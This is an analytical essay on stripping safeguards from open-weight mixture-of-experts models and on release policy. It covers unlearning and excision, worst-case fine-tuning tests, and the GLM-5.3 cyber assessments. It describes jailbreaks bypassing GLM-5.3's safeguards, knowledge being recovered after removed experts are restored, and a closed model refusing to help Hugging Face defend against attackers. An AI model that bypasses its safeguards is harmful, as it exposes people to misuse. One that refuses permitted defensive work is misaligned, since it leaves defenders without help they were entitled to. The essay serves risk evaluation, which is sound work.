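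### Documents, stolen experts and multiple-choice tests

An attacker with the right documents may not need to train the model, because filtered models can use information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions about biology papers, giving the models the abstract that contained each answer. Adding circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal activity on harmful subjects, stopped the models from using the abstracts. But every defence failed when they combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

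The same weakness should affect models with removed modules, and Shilov and colleagues expect it to affect theirs. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the documents could also read them without the model, so the model may add little. That is reassuring when the answer is in a single abstract, but less so when a model could combine many papers, fill in gaps or explain a method to someone who couldn't follow it alone.

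Keeping the removed experts creates another risk, because someone could steal them and add them to public copies of the model. Jin and colleagues in effect tested this by returning the experts to the cleaned Qwen3.5, which raised its WMDP-Bio score from 32.4% to 80.8%. There are only about 3% as many of these experts as there are original routed experts in the model, so they would also be much easier to copy and share than a whole model.

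A developer can avoid the risk of the removed experts being stolen by destroying them, but then it cannot offer the full version to biosecurity researchers. If the developer would have kept a full model on its own servers anyway, keeping the experts adds less risk, because a thief could have taken the full model instead. The untreated model needs the same protection as the experts. Qwen3.5's original weights are already public, so removing knowledge from a copy shows how REX works but doesn't keep that knowledge from anyone.

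Test scores are an imperfect measure of what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, and they built stricter versions to exclude such shortcuts. A model that knew no biology but was good at multiple-choice tests might therefore score in the forties. Qwen3.5's lower score of 32.4% after REX could mean that the cleanup disrupted how it handles biology questions as well as reducing what it knew.

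Changing the form of a question can reveal knowledge that seemed to have been removed. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) used RMU to remove geography facts from two dense Qwen models. After the deepest edits, the models' accuracy at ranking possible completions fell to 47–60%. But when the researchers asked about each possible answer separately and ranked the answers by how strongly the models favoured "yes", the correct answer came first for every fact tested.

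REX also uses RMU for its cleanup, so a similar test could show whether the excised models can still identify answers that they no longer select. Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning after training cannot by itself support a safety case for open weights. Excision supports one better because the deleted experts cannot be probed, but the knowledge left in the rest of the network could still show up when tested in another format.

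Loss-based measures cover a whole body of text and are hard to game with test-taking tricks, but they are weak evidence of whether a model could help someone carry out a difficult task. The evaluations of GRAM, selective gradient masking and DETER all rely mainly on loss, partly because the models tested were too small to do well on harder tests.

### Whether hacking can be separated from programming

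Biology suits this approach because much of the danger lies in specialised facts. Hacking depends more on skill, and a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs already has much of what it needs to exploit them. Cloud and colleagues accept that when two abilities overlap, removing one may necessarily harm the other, though they think routing could make the trade-off less severe.

Judging by benchmark scores, REX appeared to do better with cybersecurity than with biology. Qwen3.5's score on WMDP-Cyber, a similar multiple-choice test, fell from 57.6% to 28.2%. The score was 35.9% after direct fine-tuning and 27.3% when the removable experts were attached during fine-tuning. The model's MMLU score fell from 82.4% to 80.7%.

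The losses were again greatest in neighbouring subjects. Accuracy in MMLU's four computer-science subjects fell from 81.8% to 58.5%. In Gemma 4, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 71.4% to 53.6%, although fine-tuning later reversed most of the loss. Jin and colleagues' tests of general ability did not include programming, so we cannot tell from their results whether the excised models still write good code or have become worse at hacking in practice.

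Proud and Fram tried to remove the programming language Perl from Qwen3-8B, a dense model, while keeping Python and Bash. Editing a single layer could halve the model's success in Perl without much damage to the other two languages, but fine-tuning on eight examples then restored at least half of the lost Perl ability. When they edited all the layers and tried to stop in time, three of five runs damaged Bash too much before they had removed enough Perl.

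Those were edits to a finished model, and separating abilities during pretraining may work better. GRAM removed most of what its model had learned from Lisp code while keeping performance on general text and other programming languages close to normal. But Lisp has its own syntax, so developers can label Lisp files easily. Code that attacks a system is harder to label because it is usually written in the same languages as code that defends it, and may differ only in its use. GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from research papers, so removing it took away some knowledge about the field, which is different from the ability to break into a computer.

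## What architecture should count for in release decisions

Premise 5 is that the difference in effort between stripping safeguards from MoE models and from dense models is large enough to matter for release. Nobody has yet shown that MoE models take less effort, so the premise has to be tested by asking whether a developer should decide differently about publishing one if they did take somewhat less. The answer depends mostly on who has to make that effort and on whether the developer was relying on the safeguard.

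### A cost that one person pays

Once someone has stripped a model's safeguards, anyone else can copy the result. If an MoE design saved $1,000 on removing the safeguards and 1,000 people used the stripped model, the saving would be $1 per user. In practice, most users would pay nothing either way, because people often give stripped models away.

What matters for everyone else is whether at least one person strips the model and shares it. If $N$ people are able to do so, and each does it with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that a stripped copy appears is

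$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

With 10,000 such people, the chances are as follows:

| Chance that a given person strips and shares the model | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 99.3% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% |

Making safeguards take more effort to strip might halve the chance that any one person tries. That barely changes the chance that a stripped copy appears if the model is popular and has many willing hobbyists, but nearly halves it if very few people are able or willing to do the work.

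Popular models seem to be in the first situation. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, were labeled in July 2026 as having had their safeguards removed. Uploaders choose these labels, so the count may include models that still refuse and several copies of the same model. It also doesn't separate MoE models from dense ones, but it does show that stripped models are easy to find.

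Stripped versions can also appear quickly. The personal blog post *a year to fix security* (jyn.dev) reports that a stripped version of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller relative of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was public about a week after the model's release.

A hosting site can make stripped models harder to find. Hugging Face took down one model marketed for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker found many others remained and questioned how the site was applying its content policy. Stricter enforcement would not remove copies people have already downloaded, and it would affect dense and MoE models alike.

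### Where the cost still counts

The argument from copying is weaker for very large models, new ones and any with an unusually strong defence.

For very large models, the main obstacle is hardware. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so at one byte each its weights take up 320 gigabytes, enough to fill three of the GPUs that Hadetskyi and colleagues used. According to 4o4-ai's *claude mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, has argued that downloading a model's weights does not by itself give someone its full real-world effectiveness. The person also needs computing power and supporting software.

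Someone who downloads a stripped copy for free still has to pay for the hardware to run it, so hardware limits how many people can use a large stripped model more than it limits whether someone makes one. Running one may not be very expensive. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long simulated cyberattack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with closed Claude Opus models. Running a stripped copy on rented machines would cost a different amount, but these prices don't suggest that the cost of computing would stop a serious attacker.

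When a model is new, safeguards that take longer to strip give defenders more time to prepare. AISI found that the two open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It treats that gap as time to prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards. A defence that delayed stripping by three months would add usefully to that time, and an attack on the model's experts that cut the delay to three days would remove nearly all of the added time. Cutting the delay from two hours to one would make no difference to defenders.

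A strong defence could also discourage the people who now supply stripped models. If stripping cost $25,000, a criminal group or a government could still pay, but few hobbyists would, and a criminal group might keep the stripped model to itself. If hobbyists could get around the defence through a few of the model's expert modules, they would start stripping models again.

Copying also limits what a developer gains by removing dangerous knowledge. If someone teaches a model the missing subject again and shares the retrained model, nobody else needs the documents or the training. Data filtering and excision make the work harder for the first person, as a stronger refusal would. Their advantage over a stronger refusal is that fewer people are likely to have the right documents and want to publish the result.

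### Two assessments of GLM-5.2

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests both American and Chinese models. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. CAISI also found that the model's safeguards depended heavily on how someone phrased a request.

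CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on 30 cyber requests, each with a stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals). But it refused none of the 10 tasks that involved working step by step towards exploiting a software flaw without any openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did.

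This helps explain why GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks. The model has refusals that someone could strip, but on cyber tasks they seem to cover openly malicious requests better than the technical work an attacker would want.

CAISI ran the model on its own servers and left the model's refusals in place. It describes the safeguard results as a lower bound on misuse because they measure only what someone can achieve through prompts. CAISI adds in its summary that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well it resists such prompts.

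### GLM-5.3 and the argument over its release

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai planned to use the time to test and strengthen its safety controls, and that it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Z.ai then published the weights under a permissive licence.

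In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). That paper, an analysis for Anthropic published on 29 September, compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had given only to selected defenders in April because of its hacking abilities.

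*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarizes the main results of the Anthropic analysis. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On 100 tasks involving other open-source software, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while the earlier GLM-5.2 had scored zero. The gaps between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are too small to rank them with confidence.

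The safeguards were much weaker than the abilities. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them 64% to 100% of the time. Those techniques did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The techniques the team tried on both were presumably prompts, since outsiders cannot change Claude's weights. The safeguards also differ in kind, because Claude's include measures that work only for a closed model.

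Vonk puts the cost of stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200, which only the first attacker would have to pay. *Badllama 3* reported a cost of $2.50 for a dense model with 70 billion parameters. The difference is not reliable evidence about the effect of architecture, because GLM-5.3 is more than four times as large and two years newer, and the two figures may not cover the same work.

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial reason to warn people about open ones. The jyn.dev post notes this but says the company is right in this case. OpenAI has the same interest, and its president, Greg Brockman, had issued his own warning in August. Nvidia has a commercial interest in promoting open models because it sells the chips that run them and has agreed to buy Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to produce more of these models.

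Other tests support the finding that GLM-5.3 is capable. The security research company Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though the leading closed models did better.

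Lambert does not dispute that GLM-5.3 has reached Mythos Preview's level. His criticism, from early October, was about the consequences. More than a month after the weights came out, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He wrote that even an accidental release of Mythos Preview's weights in April would have sped up existing trouble rather than caused a new kind of disaster, and that people who had predicted severe harm looked likely to be wrong.

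A wave of serious software flaws came to light later that month. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. He concedes that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive period when companies must change how they maintain software. He also notes that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from Firefox users who visited it, but a real attacker would still have to get people to visit.

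The lack of attributed attacks is only modest evidence of safety. An attacker who runs a model privately leaves no record with the model's developer, and a victim may have no way to tell which model helped. But if predictions of immediate, widespread damage were correct, there should be some visible sign of it by now, and Lambert is right to hold people to those predictions.

The case offers little support for premise 5 whichever side is right. Within about two months, Z.ai's releases went from failing one of Anthropic's exploit tests completely to nearly matching a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to publish. Attackers could get much of the help they wanted through prompts. Neither fact depends on whether refusal is concentrated in a few experts, and a dense model with the same abilities and weak safeguards would have raised the same concerns.

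### Testing what an attacker would have

A developer who can't stop people from stripping a model's safeguards can use worst-case testing to find out what the stripped model could do. Before release, the developer removes the refusals, trains the model further on dangerous subjects as a capable attacker might, and measures the result.

Let $K$ be a model's score on tests of dangerous ability, $\theta$ its weights and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of changes that the developer tries. The worst case is the highest score that any of these changes produces:

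$$K_{\text{worst}} = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} K(a(\theta))$$

The developer then compares $K_{\text{worst}}$ with a fixed limit, or with what people can already get from other models.

OpenAI used this method before it released gpt-oss, which has an MoE design. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, the researchers used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges in a coding environment.

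The altered model did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which was itself below the "High" risk level in OpenAI's safety framework for those two fields. It might have slightly increased the biology capabilities available from open-weight models, but it did not advance the frontier of open-weight capabilities much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

Worst-case testing removes most of the uncertainty about refusals, because it assumes that an attacker will get rid of them. But the result is only as good as the attacks the developer tries, and better methods may appear after a release that nobody can reverse. Comparing a model with what is already available also lets the accepted level of risk rise over time, because ten releases in a row can add a lot of risk even if each adds too little to fail the test.

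Architecture affects the formula through the set of attacks, $\mathcal{A}$. An MoE design gives an attacker more kinds of changes to try, so the developer should add attacks on experts and routers to the set. These additions can raise the maximum or leave it unchanged. Suppose an undefended model scores 40 after harmful fine-tuning and 35 after an attack on its experts. The worst case is 40, with or without the second test. Fine-tuning probably gives the higher score today, since only fine-tuning can also teach the model new abilities.

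Now suppose the developer has added a defence against fine-tuning, and the score after fine-tuning is only 15. If the attack on the experts still produces 35, the defence has failed, and a developer who tested only fine-tuning would release the model based on the wrong score. Premise 5 is therefore false for a model whose refusals can already be removed by general methods, but could become true for a model whose release depends on a defence.

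A developer in the second situation would need at least four tests that a standard set might leave out:

- Changes to the routed experts, the shared experts and both together, because Wu and colleagues found that which kind mattered more varied from model to model.
- Changes to the router, scored on whether the harmful answers are detailed and correct. Zhang and colleagues found that most answers from rerouted models were of little use, so a looser score could make this attack look more dangerous than it is.
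- General attacks on the same model with the same budget of time and attempts. Without them, the developer can't tell whether the architecture adds anything to the risk.
- For a model with some experts excised, fine-tuning of the version that people will actually download, with its remaining knowledge tested in more than one question format.

TamperBench could provide the framework for testing general attacks, but its published tests don't cover changes to individual experts in a mixture-of-experts model, so those need separate tests. The people running these tests should keep the details of successful attacks private. A developer can publish how much a safeguard weakened without identifying the experts involved.

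Changes that could weaken safeguards by accident should also be tested. To fit an MoE model on a smaller machine, people sometimes delete experts, usually ones the model rarely uses. Wu and colleagues' results for gpt-oss-20b are mildly reassuring, because removing the least active experts either barely raised the model's attack success rate or lowered it. A developer could check whether this holds for its own model.

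### What laws and company policies require

The most detailed official guidance is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most advanced models should make safeguards robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks, and should take into account how they release a model. The chapter also lists vulnerability to the removal of safeguards among the factors that can make a model riskier.

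Developers can't easily monitor an open-weight model after release, so the code instead encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*).

Under a literal reading of the standard on fine-tuning attacks, trained refusal would fall short in every open-weight model for which researchers have published a serious attack. The developer would have to argue that the model is safe enough without refusals, because its abilities are limited or because it lacks the dangerous knowledge. That would push developers towards worst-case testing, although the code does not require OpenAI's version of it.

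The EU AI Act requires technical documentation that includes a model's architecture and number of parameters, but neither the act nor the code sets a separate tamper-resistance standard for MoE models. This seems sensible while the evidence is so weak, and a general requirement to withstand realistic attacks would already cover attacks on a model's experts.

When Özcan and colleagues surveyed American policy in July 2025, it included much less about tampering. President Trump had withdrawn his predecessor's order on safety standards and reporting for advanced models, and the main federal guidance on managing AI risk was voluntary. No enforceable federal framework dealt specifically with open-weight models. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same month, encouraged open models and let developers decide whether to release them.

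CAISI's tests add public evidence, but they come too late to serve as a condition for release. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the weights came out, and published its assessment of GLM-5.3 about as long after that model's release. Defenders could still use a bad result as a warning, but attackers could already download the model by then.

Özcan and colleagues found that China's rules for generative AI applied to both open and closed models but focused on areas such as content control and intellectual property. The United Kingdom had a government institute that tested advanced models but no framework specific to open weights. None of the national rules in their survey depended on a model's architecture.

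Companies' own policies varied even more. Özcan and colleagues report that Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, had published a method for filtering inputs but no comparable framework for testing for dangerous abilities. Meta had a safety framework but released the weights of its most advanced models without publishing an assessment against it. One company could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

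Licences don't reliably stop people from stripping safeguards. Meta's licence prohibited military use, yet Chinese researchers allegedly used one of its models for military purposes. A licence that prohibited stripping would be at least as hard to enforce, since people could do it privately on their own machines.

### Competing positions on release

Supporters of openness give several reasons for publishing weights even when people can strip the safeguards. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change says the clearest reason is that open models prevent a mass concentration of power. Open models also typically cost less to use.

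Open-weight models can help cybersecurity defenders directly. When attackers broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 after a commercial closed model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). An opinion piece from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *when guardrails go wrong*, presents this as a clear example of open models making defence easier, and accuses closed-model companies of lobbying to hold back their competitors.

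In the Hugging Face example, the refusal itself did harm. Investigating an attack can look much like carrying one out, so a model that refuses to help with attacks may also refuse to help investigate them. But a model that helps defenders unconditionally will also help attackers. Whether that does more good than harm depends on which side can use the help sooner. The balance may be less favourable in biology, where a defence can take far longer to produce and distribute than a software fix.

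Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of what it could do. Through its Project Glasswing programme, it gave the model to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so one company's decision to withhold its model gave defenders time but did not keep the ability from the public.

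An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments focus less on guardrails and export bans and more on securing public and private systems. This is a strong objection to relying on restrictions alone. But restrictions that delay bad actors by a few months are still valuable if organisations use the time to install fixes, which jyn.dev describes as the hard part that remains.

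A developer that withholds models above a certain level of ability needs no special rule for MoE models, provided it measures ability with refusals removed. A model that crosses the limit after harmful fine-tuning stays private whatever its architecture. If the developer tests with refusals in place, a model may seem less capable than it is, but this error is equally possible with dense and MoE models.

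Staged release lies between full publication and withholding. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which a developer opens a model further only with credible evidence that it can manage the risks. REX would also allow a developer to publish a version without certain experts and keep the full one for approved users.

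The two-week delay was probably too short to do much for GLM-5.3's safeguards, given how easily Anthropic's team got past them a month after the weights came out. It may still have helped the security partners fix flaws in their own software. A longer delay would also give outside researchers a chance to attack the experts and the router before publication, but only if they could work with the weights under controlled conditions, not just through a website or programming interface.

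OpenAI released gpt-oss once worst-case tests had shown an acceptable result. This approach allows more openness than a general policy of withholding models, and it doesn't require the developer to trust refusals that outsiders can remove. But the public has to trust the developer's choice of attacks and its judgement of what counts as acceptable, and a company that wants to release a model has an interest in both. Independent testers could repeat the most important attacks. If the developer of an MoE model claims that its safeguards resist tampering, the repeated attacks should include some on the experts.
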